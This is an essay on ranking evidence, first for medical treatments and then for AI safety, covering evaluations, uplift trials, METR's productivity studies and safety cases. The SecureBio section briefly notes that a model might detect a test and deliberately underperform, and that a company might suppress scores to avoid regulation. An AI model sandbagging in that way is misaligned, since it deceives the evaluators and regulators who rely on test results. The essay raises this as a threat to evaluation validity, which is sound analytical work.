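Jeremy Howick and colleagues intended the 2011 Oxford levels as a rule of thumb for busy doctors that would usually point to the best evidence but sometimes fail. Blunt (2015), in *Hierarchies of Evidence in Evidence-Based Medicine*, replies that the value of a rule of thumb depends on the evidence that it works. Howick's own example of a good one is the Ottawa Ankle Rules, which doctors use to decide which injured ankles to X-ray. Those rules are justified because patients do better when doctors follow them.

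Blunt looked for similar evidence about hierarchies and found none. A review of courses in evidence-based medicine found that students learned more about appraising studies, but their attitudes, skills and behaviour didn't change. The reviewers found no studies of whether the training helped patients. Sharon Straus and Finlay McAlister, two defenders of evidence-based medicine, thought a trial would be unethical because the control group would have to practise without evidence. Blunt answers that nobody proposes this, and that the control group could use their own judgement or a rival system.

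Blunt puts the burden of proof on the defenders of hierarchies because he thinks hierarchies leave out whether a particular patient is likely to respond like the average one, which a doctor needs to know. They rate the evidence for a treatment's average effect. If responses often differ in ways that matter, a hierarchy could mislead doctors even when its grades are accurate. Blunt admits that nobody has measured how common this is.

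The best answer is that doctors have to use some rule, and the alternatives have no better record. Blunt sketches two alternatives. The first starts every body of evidence at very low and upgrades it for any good reason, including evidence that the treatment works similarly in everyone. The second lists situations that count as strong evidence. He concedes that these would need testing too, and that a hierarchy might serve as a stopgap if nothing else were practical. Until some system has been shown to help patients, it is reasonable to prefer one with good arguments behind it and some evidence that findings given its top grade tend to last. The 2024 results, which Blunt could not have known, provide a little of that evidence.

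But this answer justifies much less than doctors usually assume when they consult a hierarchy. It supports treating a high grade as a sign that an average effect will last. It gives little reason to care whether a body of evidence is rated low or very low, and no reason to think that grading improves care. Researchers could test whether grading improves care without requiring anyone to ignore evidence. They could randomly assign guideline panels to use GRADE or one of Blunt's alternatives on the evidence available ten years ago, with the treatments' names disguised, and then see whose recommendations would have served patients better.

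## Combining design and track record in one ranking

A panel can combine a method's design and track record by starting from the error rate that the design implies and updating it with the method's results on questions with known answers. The less those questions resemble the new one, the less the results should count.

### From a design to an expected error rate

Suppose a panel is judging small, unblinded trials in which patients report their own pain. The usual significance threshold implies a false-alarm rate of 5%, but the lack of blinding could raise it. The panel decides to give the 5% estimate as much weight as a record of 20 earlier tests with one false alarm.

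Statisticians write this starting guess as Beta(1, 19), a probability distribution over the possible false-alarm rates. The two numbers act as counts of false alarms and correct negatives, so the expected rate is 1/20, or 5%. If researchers have run 40 such trials on treatments now known to do nothing for pain, and 12 found a benefit, we add 12 false alarms and 28 correct negatives to get counts of 13 and 47. The expected rate rises to 13/60, or about 22%.

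Suppose also that a fifth of the treatments tested work, and that the trials have 80% power, meaning they detect 80% of the treatments that work. Out of 1,000 treatments, 200 work and the trials detect 160 of them. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the other 800 produce 40 false findings, so 80% of the positive findings are true. With a 22% rate, they produce about 173 false findings, and only 48% of the positive findings are true.

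If the new question is about fatigue, the panel might count each pain test as half a test. That adds 6 false alarms and 14 correct negatives, so the expected false alarm rate is 7/40, or 17.5%. At that rate, 53% of positive findings are true. If the question is about deaths, the panel could reasonably ignore the pain tests, since patients' expectations hardly affect whether they die.

| Method | Expected false-alarm rate | Power | Positive findings that are true |
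| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trials, judged by design alone | 5% | 80% | 80% |
| Trials, full record | 22% | 80% | 48% |
| Trials, record at half weight | 17.5% | 80% | 53% |
| Observational method with a long record | 5% | 70% | 78% |

The observational method in the last row misses more of the treatments that work, but its 5% false-alarm rate is based on so many tests that the starting guess no longer matters. The trials rank slightly above it on design alone, but well below it if even half of their track record is counted.

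A shorter observational record would need the same adjustment as the trials' record. If the design suggested a false alarm rate of 25%, again weighted as 20 tests, and researchers then found 5 false alarms in 100 tests, the expected rate would be 10/120, or 8%. About 68% of the method's positive findings would be true, so it would still rank ahead of the trials.

The weight of 20 tests is a judgement, and the ranking can depend on it. If the panel had given its 5% guess for the trials the weight of 200 tests, the same record would have raised the expected rate only to 9%. About 69% of the trials' findings would then be true, just enough to rank trials first again. A panel that wanted to keep trials first could always find a weight that achieved this, so it should choose the weight before it sees the record. Past experience can guide the choice. The three drug-safety designs that Schuemie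 and colleagues tested should have given 5% false alarms but gave between 50% and 72%, so the nominal rate should get hardly any weight for studies of that kind.

### How far to discount an old record

The power prior, a standard technique that Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen proposed in 2000, counts old data at a fraction of its weight. *From priors to performance* (2026) explains that a weight of 0 discards the old data and a weight of 1 counts it in full. For yes-or-no results, *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) gives the arithmetic used in the fatigue example. The panel could also give each earlier set of tests its own weight, as in some of the methods that *Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data* (2026) reviews.

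Researchers have had no agreed way to choose the weight. Reznik (2026) derives a formula for it in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*. For a single rate, the best weight is 1/(1 + 2ND), where N is the number of old tests and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the old rate is from the new one and is zero when they are equal. If the true false-alarm rate is 30% for pain trials and 23% for fatigue trials, D is about 0.013, and the best weight for 40 old tests is about a half.

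The formula also caps the value of an old record at that of 1/(2D) new tests, however many old tests there are. The cap is about 38 new tests in this example. If the rates are 30% and 50%, even 1,000 old tests count for only about six new ones. Reznik calculates that using a large, badly matched record at full weight is much worse than having no record. The exact weight matters less, since using twice the best weight reduces accuracy only slightly.

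The panel can use this formula only as a rough guide, because Reznik assumes a much vaguer starting guess than one worth 20 tests. The panel also can't calculate D directly, because it doesn't know the false-alarm rate for the new question. Reznik suggests estimating D from how much earlier records differ from one another. If trials of pain, nausea and dizziness all had similar false-alarm rates, trials of fatigue probably do too. If the only record is for pain, the panel has to use what it knows about how the errors arise to judge how similar the rates for fatigue and pain are.

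### Methods with no record

Many methods have never been tested on questions with known answers. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann modelled sources of unknown reliability in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). In their simplest model, a source either is always right or answers at random.

Suppose the panel gives a new method a 50% chance of being sound, and an unsound method would find an effect half the time, whether or not the treatment works. Suppose also that one treatment in five works. In 1,000 such cases, the method is sound in 500 and finds an effect only for the 100 treatments that work. It is unsound in the other 500 and finds an effect in 250, of which 50 are real. So 150 of the 350 positive findings are true, and 100 come from a sound method. One positive finding should raise the panel's belief that the treatment works from 20% to 43% and lower its trust in the method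 from 50% to 29%.

The panel can therefore learn something about a method from how surprising its results are, even before it knows the right answers. Readers of Bem's experiments, for example, had more reason to doubt the experiments than to believe in precognition.

Bovens and Hartmann also found that a second positive result from the same source can be better evidence than one from a different source. Suppose the panel gives each method a 10% chance of being sound, and an unsound method finds an effect 10% of the time. Two positive results from two different methods raise the probability that the treatment works from 20% to 53%. Two from the same method raise it to 75%, because an unsound method would rarely find an effect twice in a row.

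This holds only if each result from an unsound method is independent of the others, but studies of the same medical records tend to repeat the same error. If the error repeats perfectly, the second result leaves the probability at 35%, where it was after the first. For most medical evidence, then, agreement between methods with different weaknesses should count for more than repeated results from the same method.

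### When a finding applies somewhere else

Someone deciding whether to reduce class sizes in India could rely on a trial from the United States or on an observational study from India. The Indian study would be wrong by the amount of its bias, and even a perfectly run American trial would be wrong by the difference between the true effects in the two countries.

Pritchett and Sandefur (2013), in *Context Matters for Size*, compared these errors. A randomized trial in India found that smaller classes lowered test scores by 0.064 standard deviations, which is close to no effect. An observational analysis of the same data estimated a fall of 0.027, an error of 0.037. Applying the American trial's gain of 0.27 to India would give an error of 0.33, nine times as large. The local observational estimate also had the smaller error in their four other comparisons, which covered class size, private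 schooling and the effect of education on wages. Pritchett and Sandefur call the exercise illustrative because so few places have both kinds of estimate.

In a later paper, *Learning from Experiments When Context Matters* (2015), they report the same pattern for microcredit and migration programmes. The local estimate's advantage shrinks as more trials are run elsewhere, but it may not disappear. In *Let's Take the Con Out of Randomized Control Trials in Development*, Pritchett (2021) calculates that predicting the effect of private schooling from rigorous studies alone would give errors three times as large as using each country's own biased estimate. That figure depends on what he considers plausible assumptions about the true effects.

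Berk Özler, an economist at the World Bank, criticized the 2013 paper on the bank's blog. One study in it found an effect of 3.5 standard deviations, which Pritchett and Sandefur call suspect. Some of their measurements of bias compare a crude observational estimate with a more careful observational estimate instead of a trial, so both may share a bias. Özler also doubts that anyone bases policy on a single foreign trial and ignores local conditions. But he agrees that results from one place are a poor guide to results elsewhere, whatever method produced them. He had reviewed studies of cash transfers in which every effect on schooling was positive, yet the predicted range for a new programme's effect still included zero.

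Trial results also differ partly by chance, so they can look less transferable than they are. The economist Rachael Meager reanalysed seven randomized trials of microcredit, which offers small loans to poor households. About 60% of the variation between the trials' results was sampling noise, according to VoxDev's *Understanding the average effect of microcredit* (2019). Pritchett and Sandefur's comparison is therefore fair when someone applies the result of a single trial elsewhere, but too pessimistic when they apply the average of all seven.

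With several trials, researchers can check directly how well results transfer. The International Growth Centre (IGC) recommends asking whether trials at some sites predict the results at others. Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong (2026), in *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity*, did this with the microcredit trials by leaving out one country and predicting its result from the other six. They described each country by its interest rates, loan sizes and way of promoting the loans. They then measured how much of the left-out country's difference from the average of the other six was of a kind the six gave no information about. This share was 46% for Bosnia and 89% for Morocco.

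Under strong assumptions about how these features combine, the other trials implied that microcredit would raise household revenue in Bosnia by between 37 and 127 units. The effect measured in Bosnia's own trial was 80. Under the same assumptions, the predicted effect in Morocco ranged from −1,653 to 4,763, and the measured effect was 81. The success for Bosnia is fragile, because the range included zero once Boyarsky and colleagues allowed for sampling error, and in four of the seven ways they split the data, no solution satisfied all the assumptions. The distance measure looks more useful than the prediction, because it needs no results from the new place. A panel could use something similar to decide how heavily to discount a record.

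Cartwright's *A philosopher's view of the long road from RCTs to effectiveness* (2011) separates the claim that a treatment "works somewhere", which trials support, from the claim that it "will work for us", which is what doctors need. A treatment usually works only in combination with other factors, so its average effect depends on how many people have them. Suppose a drug prevents 25 deaths per 1,000 among people with a certain enzyme and none among everyone else. If 80% of a trial's patients have the enzyme, the trial will find 20 deaths prevented per 1,000. In a town where only 40% have it, the drug will prevent 10. Someone who knows about the enzyme can easily adjust the result, but the trial alone won't reveal the enzyme's role.

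More trials don't solve this unless they include people like the ones in question. In *What evidence should guidelines take note of?*, Cartwright argues that a theory that has predicted well in similar settings can deserve more trust than a better-supported theory that nobody has tested in them. The same applies to methods, so similarity can matter more than the length of a record, as it does in Reznik's formula.

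When nobody has studied the people in question, knowing how a cause works can help show whether it affects them. Williamson (2019), in *Establishing causal claims in medicine*, gives examples from the International Agency for Research on Cancer. The agency had no human studies of benzo[a]pyrene, which causes cancer in animals, but concluded that it also causes cancer in people because there was excellent evidence that it acts in much the same way in both. The agency did not extend to people the finding that d-limonene causes cancer in male rats, because the damage depends on a protein that only male rats have.

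These judgements can change too. In 2000 the agency lowered its cancer rating for DEHP, a plasticizer, because the chemical seemed to cause tumours in rats and mice by a mechanism that doesn't exist in humans. By 2011 researchers had found other mechanisms, some of them relevant to humans, and the agency raised the rating again.

### Benefits and harms need different rankings

Stegenga argues that even if trials are the best way to detect benefits, they may not be the best way to detect harms. He says most serious harms from treatments are discovered after approval, usually through observational analyses of doctors' reports. Researchers tend to choose patients and outcomes that help a trial detect a benefit, which can make the trial worse at detecting harm.

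Trial size is another reason. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 1,000 people has less than a 10% chance of seeing a single case. If a million people then take it, about 100 will develop liver failure. Suppose the panel gives such a harm a 20% chance of being real, and the trial has 10% power to detect it and a 5% false-alarm rate. A trial that finds nothing lowers the probability only to 19%, so the panel learns almost nothing about the harm from it, even though the trial ranks high for benefits.

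Doctors' reports can find most of the harms and still be unreliable, since a system that raised an alarm about every drug would find every harm. An alarm from the case-control design that Schuemie and colleagues tested, for example, would mean little. A panel should keep separate records of misses and false alarms. It can then use a method that misses few harms to raise suspicions and one with few false alarms to check them.

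### Choosing easy tests

If a good record earns a method a higher rank, people who use or sell the method have a reason to choose tests it will pass. The trials of pain treatments had 12 false alarms in 40 tests. Suppose their supporters add 160 easy tests, in which patients can't influence the outcome, and get only 3 false alarms, bringing the record to 15 in 200. If the easy tests count in full, the expected false-alarm rate falls to 7% and the estimated share of positive findings that are true rises from 48% to 73%, even though the trials are no better at studying pain than before.

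A panel that examined the new tests would discount them because they don't resemble its question, but it might see only the total. Researchers who know which questions are the negative controls can also keep changing an analysis until it passes. They could even use a method that never finds anything, which would be useless despite never raising a false alarm.

The closest real evidence concerns selection, which can distort a track record without any cheating. Pritchett and Sandefur describe Hunt Allcott and Sendhil Mullainathan's study of 14 randomized trials of energy-saving programmes in the United States. The power companies that agreed to take part had characteristics associated with larger effects, so the trials probably overstated what the programmes would achieve elsewhere. In Kenya, hiring extra teachers on contract raised test scores when a charity ran the programme and had no effect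 when the education ministry ran it. If capable organizations are also the ones that agree to trials, the published results will make many programmes look better than they usually are.

Someone with no stake in the method should therefore choose the tests, preferably by drawing them at random from the questions that panels face. The researchers shouldn't know which treatments are thought to be useless, and they should commit to publishing every result. Even then, a public set of tests will lose value as people tune their methods to it, so the testers must keep replacing the questions.

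Ranking by design creates similar temptations. Researchers can label a trial randomized and choose an outcome that hides harm, as the rosiglitazone trial's combined outcome did. A panel is harder to fool if it requires both a sound design and a relevant record.

### Alternatives to a hierarchy

Stegenga prefers quality assessment tools to hierarchies. These tools score studies on up to 35 features and give each feature whatever weight seems justified. A hierarchy always loses information, because a ranking can be derived from scores but not converted back into them. He also objects that hierarchies offer no way to combine different kinds of evidence, and that in practice people ignore whatever ranks low.

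Stegenga is right that a ranking loses information. If 80% of one method's positive findings are true and 78% of another's are, a panel should treat the two as nearly equal, but it can't tell from their order that they are so close. A detailed score can still be inaccurate, though. Someone has to decide how many points blinding is worth, and nobody knows whether studies with high scores are right more often without checking scores against known answers. Stegenga also warns against overestimating the rigour of these scoring tools.

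Jeremy Howick defends a revised hierarchy. As Stegenga describes it, Howick would keep the usual order for most cases but weigh together all evidence of high enough quality, including non-randomized studies and evidence about how a treatment works. Stegenga replies that critics and defenders disagree precisely about what counts as high quality, and that Howick doesn't explain how to weigh the evidence. He concludes that Howick has in effect abandoned hierarchies.

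That last charge seems mostly about wording, since people can keep a default order and still depart from it for good reasons. Stegenga identifies real gaps, but error rates would fill much of them. Evidence is of high quality if the method that produced it has a low expected error rate for the question, and it should count in proportion to how much more often the method finds an effect when there is one than when there isn't.

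In 2005, Robyn Bluhm proposed replacing the hierarchy with a network. Stegenga compares her idea to the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill's advice to consider many kinds of evidence before concluding that one thing causes another. A network fits cases like the cancer agency's, where animal studies and laboratory work each made the other more informative. It helps less when studies conflict. The doctor already knows that the trial and the medical records are both relevant, but needs to know how far to trust each. Stegenga is sympathetic but says that the alternatives to hierarchies remain undeveloped.

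The EBM+ movement has a more detailed proposal. Its supporters think that establishing a causal claim normally requires showing both that the cause and effect are correlated and that some mechanism connects them. *The EBM+ movement* (Wilde, 2023) describes how reviewers rate the correlation and the existence of a mechanism separately, on a seven-step scale from "established" to "ruled out", using clinical and laboratory studies for both. The causal claim gets the lower of the two ratings. To apply the claim to other patients, reviewers also rate how similar the mechanisms are in those patients and in the patients studied.

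Howick's main objection is that reasoning from mechanisms has a bad track record. He lists treatments that doctors recommended because they seemed bound to work, but which proved useless or harmful. One is the grommet, a small tube that surgeons put in the eardrum to drain fluid from a child's ear. Wilde reports that grommets are now thought not to benefit children with this fluid, even though the mechanism sounds convincing. Howick's list has the same weakness as a list of failed trials, since he doesn't count the times such reasoning was right. Supporters of EBM+ also don't propose relying on mechanisms alone, and they would have required evidence that children with grommets did better.

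Howick also points to treatments that doctors rightly accepted from clinical studies alone. Supporters reply that enough good trials can show that some mechanism exists, even if nobody knows what it is. This answers the objection, but it means the requirement adds little when the trials are good. It matters most when trials are weak or their results are hard to believe. Williamson thinks knowledge of how the ECMO machine works was stronger evidence than the first ECMO trial, which had only one control patient. He also thinks the lack of any mechanism is the best reason to reject positive trials of homeopathy and precognition.

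The combined rule can include evidence of mechanism in the starting probability that a treatment works. If the treatments are so implausible that only 1% of them work, only 14% of the positive findings from trials with 80% power and a 5% false alarm rate will be correct, instead of 80%. Williamson considers such starting probabilities too subjective. But rating a mechanism also takes judgement, and people can check a starting probability by counting how often treatments with similar support turned out to work. EBM+ has no track record yet. Wilde endorses a suggestion by Mattia Andreoletti and David Teira to try rival approaches in a pilot committee and score them against known results.

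The doctor can replace the ranking with a calculation that combines the trial's relative risk of 0.98 with the medical records' corrected figure of 0.66, weighting each by its precision. The trial gets 83% of the weight and the records get 17%. The combined relative risk is 0.92 (interval 0.72 to 1.17), or 8 fewer deaths per 1,000 (range 28 fewer to 17 more). This assumes that the trial was unbiased and that the negative controls share the bias that affects deaths. If both assumptions hold, the doctor still can't tell whether the drug helps, but she can be fairly sure it prevents far fewer than the 60 deaths per 1,000 that the records first suggested.

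## Ranking evidence about AI safety by design

Companies and regulators judging whether an AI model is safe face much the same problem as the doctor. They have several kinds of evidence that can conflict, and no equivalent of GRADE to help them weigh it. They also have less time. A heart drug tested 20 years ago is still the same drug, but AI companies replace their best models every few months, and evidence about one model may not hold for the next.

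### What each kind of evidence can support

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, separates tests of what a model can produce from tests of what people can do with it. A model might correctly answer a question about dangerous viruses without helping an attacker, who could have found the answer online or might not know how to use it.

| Kind of evidence | What it supports if it reveals a problem | What it supports if it reveals none |
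| --- | --- | --- |
| Theoretical argument | The harm is plausible enough to investigate | The harm would need something that the model or its users lack |
| Evaluation | The model can do the task, or tends to behave that way, under test conditions | It can't or doesn't, if the testers tried hard enough to make it |
| Expert probing | At least one way to cause the problem exists | These experts did not find one in the time they had |
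| Uplift trial | People like the participants do better with the model | Any improvement is probably below some limit |
| Monitoring of use | Somebody is attempting or doing the harmful thing | Nobody is doing it in a way the monitoring can detect |
| Incident | The harm can happen | Very little, unless there have been many chances for it to happen |

Evaluations are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Many are benchmarks, fixed sets of questions that let researchers compare models. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) discusses GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level science questions on which experts with PhDs score only 65%. A high score is good evidence that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It is weaker evidence about other sciences, and Salaudeen and colleagues think it gives little support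 to the claim that the model can reason in general.

A model may also be able to do something but be unlikely to do it. Guidance from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, lists propensity evaluations, which measure that likelihood, as a separate kind of test.

In expert probing, which overlaps with red-teaming, specialists try to make a model misbehave or reveal dangerous knowledge. One success proves a weakness exists, but a failure may only mean the specialists ran out of ideas. An uplift trial randomly assigns people to do a task with or without the model, so it can show what difference the model makes. Monitoring covers real users instead of volunteers, but it has no comparison group, so it can't show whether those users would have managed without the model.

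An incident shows that a harm is possible. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* mentions several hacking incidents in 2026 that involved AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves), so nobody now needs a theoretical argument that agents can do this. A lack of incidents is much weaker evidence of safety. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the one that destroyed it in 1986. By the formula for short records, nine flights without a disaster can't rule out a failure rate of 28%.

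### SecureBio's ranking for biological risk

In *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, proposes a ranking of evidence about whether AI makes biological attacks more likely. Theoretical arguments are at the bottom. Above them are evaluations, which in this ranking include expert probing, and then uplift trials in real laboratories. Actual attacks and near-misses are at the top. Demonstrations, such as a transcript of one alarming conversation, don't have their own level because SecureBio considers them a way of presenting evidence.

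Theoretical arguments persuaded many people to take the risk seriously and to pay for better evidence, but they don't convince sceptics. Uplift trials come closest to answering the real question without anyone getting hurt, but a large enough trial costs millions of dollars. A benchmark costs tens or hundreds of thousands to develop and much less to run on each new model. SecureBio compares evaluations to laboratory studies of a drug, which fall between reasoning about how the drug should work and testing it on patients.

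An evaluation can overstate or understate a model's abilities. A model will score too high if the answers were in its training data, and too low if the testers put in less effort than a determined attacker would or if it detects the test and deliberately underperforms. A company could also suppress its model's performance on a test that might trigger regulation. A poor score can still help rule out a danger if the testers were thorough in drawing out the model's abilities. SecureBio adds that wrongly clearing a dangerous model would do far more harm than a false alarm.

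Incidents rank at the top here, although medical hierarchies put reports of single cases near the bottom. Doctors usually want to know a treatment's average effect, which one patient can't reveal, while the question here is partly whether a catastrophe can happen at all. But an attack would not automatically show that AI was responsible. SecureBio expects the first attackers who benefit from AI to be people who were almost capable already, so investigators would struggle to prove that AI made the difference.

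SecureBio's single ranking therefore combines realism and experimental control, although evidence can have one without the other. An incident is completely realistic but has no comparison group, while an uplift trial has a comparison group but takes place in an artificial setting. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) proposes separate levels for the internal and external validity of tests on AI systems. Two ratings are less convenient than one, but a regulator could see from them which kind of validity is missing.

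SecureBio thinks researchers might repeat a large uplift trial once a year, but not for every new model. A reader of the article pointed out in a comment that if models only become more capable, a finding that one of them helps people will probably hold for its successors, but a reassuring finding of no help may not.

SecureBio suggests using each trial to improve cheaper evaluations. Researchers would record where a model failed to help participants, build evaluations to test for those failures, and check whether newer models still have them. If evaluation scores tracked how much the models helped people, evaluations could replace most trials. The heart drug flecainide shows why this needs careful checking, because it suppressed irregular heartbeats but led to more deaths.

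### The Active Site trial

SecureBio considers only one uplift trial so far to be large enough. The research organization Active Site ran it in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people with little laboratory experience worked for eight weeks, without human guidance, on tasks that modelled parts of a complex biological procedure. All of them could use the internet, and 77 chosen at random could also use the leading AI models of the time, with the safety filters switched off.

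The study's design was strong by medical standards. The team registered its plan in advance, an independent statistician assigned participants to groups, and the people who judged success didn't know who had used AI. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

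The results showed signs of a modest benefit. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When they pooled all the tasks after seeing the results, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

This trial was a weak test whose result people could easily mistake for good news. The team had expected about 19% of the comparison group to succeed, but so few did that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

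What the trial can rule out depends on how one measures the effect. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it, a gain of 15 percentage points. The trial's interval runs from a loss of about 10 points to a gain of 7, so it is good evidence against a gain that large. But 27% is also 2.25 times 12%, and the interval for the relative effect includes an increase of that size, so the trial is poor evidence against a doubling. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports in a post about the trial's lessons that the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat, which seems about right.

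Both groups in the trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. The models had done very well on biology benchmarks, where leading models outperform experts, but Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not notice wrong answers or know what to ask next. The participants may also have used the models badly, and people with more practice might have gained more. Hong and colleagues can't separate these explanations, and they warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case.

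If a GRADE panel were asked whether today's models help novices, it would start this trial at high certainty. It would probably take off two levels for imprecision, because the results are compatible with AI having greatly raised or greatly lowered the success rate, and a third for indirectness, because the trial tested models from 2025. The trial would end up at very low certainty, even though its researchers did almost everything right.

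### A result that dated within a year

METR's trial of AI assistance shows how quickly a result can go out of date. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI.

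Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers were allowed to use AI. Before the study, they had expected AI to cut the time per task by 24%, and experts in economics and machine learning had expected cuts of 39% and 38%. After the study, the programmers still estimated that AI had made them 20% faster.

Benchmarks and experiments with artificial tasks had given a very different impression, with one experiment finding a 56% gain in speed. The two kinds of evidence can be reconciled, because benchmarks usually use automatic tests to check whether a program works, while these projects also required documentation, thorough tests and a particular style. In preliminary work, Becker and colleagues found that AI agents often got the core of a task right but left the rest unfinished. They cautioned that AI might well help on smaller or less familiar projects, and that later models might help on the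 projects they studied.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The figures below come from METR (2026).

| Programmers | Period | Change in time per task with AI (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The original 16 | February to June 2025 | 19% longer (2% to 39% longer) |
| 10 of the original 16 | From August 2025 | 18% shorter (38% shorter to 9% longer) |
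| 47 new programmers | From August 2025 | 4% shorter (15% shorter to 9% longer) |

METR thinks the later figures probably understate the benefit of AI. Some programmers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Some were also less likely to finish a task once they learned they couldn't use AI for it. Random assignment can't correct for tasks that never entered the trial, and unfinished tasks bias the comparison in the same way as patients dropping out of a medical trial. METR concluded that its data were only very weak evidence of how much had changed.

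By November 2026, METR was relying on other kinds of evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI assistance accounted for around 80% of the acceleration. The estimate comes mainly from trends in benchmark scores, which cover tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement.

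The Indian Express reports that staff using the most capable internal model estimated that AI made them around 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, and the 2025 trial supports that judgement, since its programmers were wrong even about whether AI was speeding them up. Outsiders can't check much of the rest, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful.

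Ranked by strength of design, this investigation falls well below a randomized trial. It also measures something different, the progress of a whole company. But it is probably a better guide to how much AI speeds up AI research now than a sound trial of models that have long since been replaced.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It presents evidence and explains why that evidence supports the claim, without ranking the methods used. The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and other dangerous industries followed. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the evidence into seven families, including test results, expert judgement and data from use.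 It treats these as overlapping ways of looking at evidence and doesn't rank them.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes how a company could argue that its model is incapable of causing a catastrophe. Specialists first list the ways someone could use the model to cause one. For each, they design a safer task that the model would have to be able to do to cause a catastrophe in that way. The company then trains the model specifically on these tasks and shows that it still fails. Finally, the company argues that the specialists haven't missed an important way and that the model won't become more capable while it is in use.

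Each step needs its own kind of evidence. Theory and expert probing help find the routes, evaluations test the tasks, and monitoring can reveal whether the model or its users have changed. Ranking these methods against each other would be pointless, because even a perfect evaluation can't make up for a route that nobody listed.

The same structure makes a safety case fragile. If the argument has four premises, each with an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is only 81%. If the risk of catastrophe is 1% whenever a premise is false, the total risk is at least about 0.19%, almost twice the 0.1% limit that Clymer and colleagues give as an example. In practice, nobody knows these probabilities well. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) reports significant doubt among practitioners that anyone can reliably put an absolute probability on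 a safety case. Reviewers still have to judge how strongly each piece of evidence supports its premise, which is the problem an evidence hierarchy tries to solve.

Feakins and colleagues object that safety cases for AI mostly argue that a finished model is safe because testers found nothing wrong with it. Aircraft are safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout their development, and test flights are only one part of the argument for their safety. A safety case written at the end can become "paper safety", a document used merely to approve what the company had already decided to do.

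Clymer and colleagues recommend that outside experts write an opposing "risk case" for regulators to read alongside the company's safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, and that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. An opposing case still seems worth having, because the company wants its own safety case to succeed.

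### How much proof to require

In 2025 Rishi Bommasani and colleagues pointed out in *Science* that AI policy has hardly any established process for deciding which findings are credible. Health policy uses GRADE for this. The closest equivalent in AI is an international scientific report by 96 experts, who chose their sources largely by their own judgement. Standards of evidence also differ between fields. Economic policy, for example, gives theoretical arguments more weight than health policy does.

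An earlier article by Bommasani and colleagues, which Casper and colleagues quote, argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments make major policy commitments. The best reason is that predictions about AI can be badly wrong. Experts expected a gain of 15 percentage points in the Active Site trial and a large gain in speed in METR's first trial, and neither appeared. Costly restrictions based on such forecasts might have brought little benefit.

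Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose, some harms are hard to measure, and a harm that has never happened leaves no data. Requiring a high standard of proof therefore means neglecting certain risks, however serious they are. They also cite a doctor who told the US Congress in 1965 that it should take no action on tobacco without reasonably positive evidence. The tobacco industry used such demands to delay regulation for years.

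The two sides agree on more than this suggests. Bommasani and colleagues also cite the tobacco industry as a warning, and they want governments to encourage testing before release, protect outside researchers and monitor harms. Casper and colleagues accept that limited knowledge can be a legitimate reason to postpone rules about what companies may do with their models. But they think it is a reason to hurry with rules about process, such as registering models, reporting incidents and letting outsiders assess risks, because these rules produce the missing evidence. Companies may object to the paperwork or fear that process rules will lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues answer that the burden is fairly light, and that stricter rules would follow only if the new information persuaded people they were needed.

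How much proof to require depends on the consequences of being wrong. A rule that would prevent a harm 100 times as costly as the rule is worth adopting if the probability of that harm is above 1%. If the rule cost a hundredth as much and worked equally well, the threshold would be 0.01%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues quote, object that there is no past data to calibrate predictions about the most extreme risks. The lack of data is a good reason to distrust precise figures, but it doesn't entitle a government to assume that the probability is below 1%.

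Requiring a randomized trial before acting would usually mean acting too late. The Active Site trial ended in August 2025, but its results didn't come out until February 2026. METR concedes that rigorous long-term studies don't fit companies' release schedules. Most decisions about new models will have to rest on evaluations, so asking for stronger proof will help only if evaluations are usually right.

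## The track record of AI safety tests

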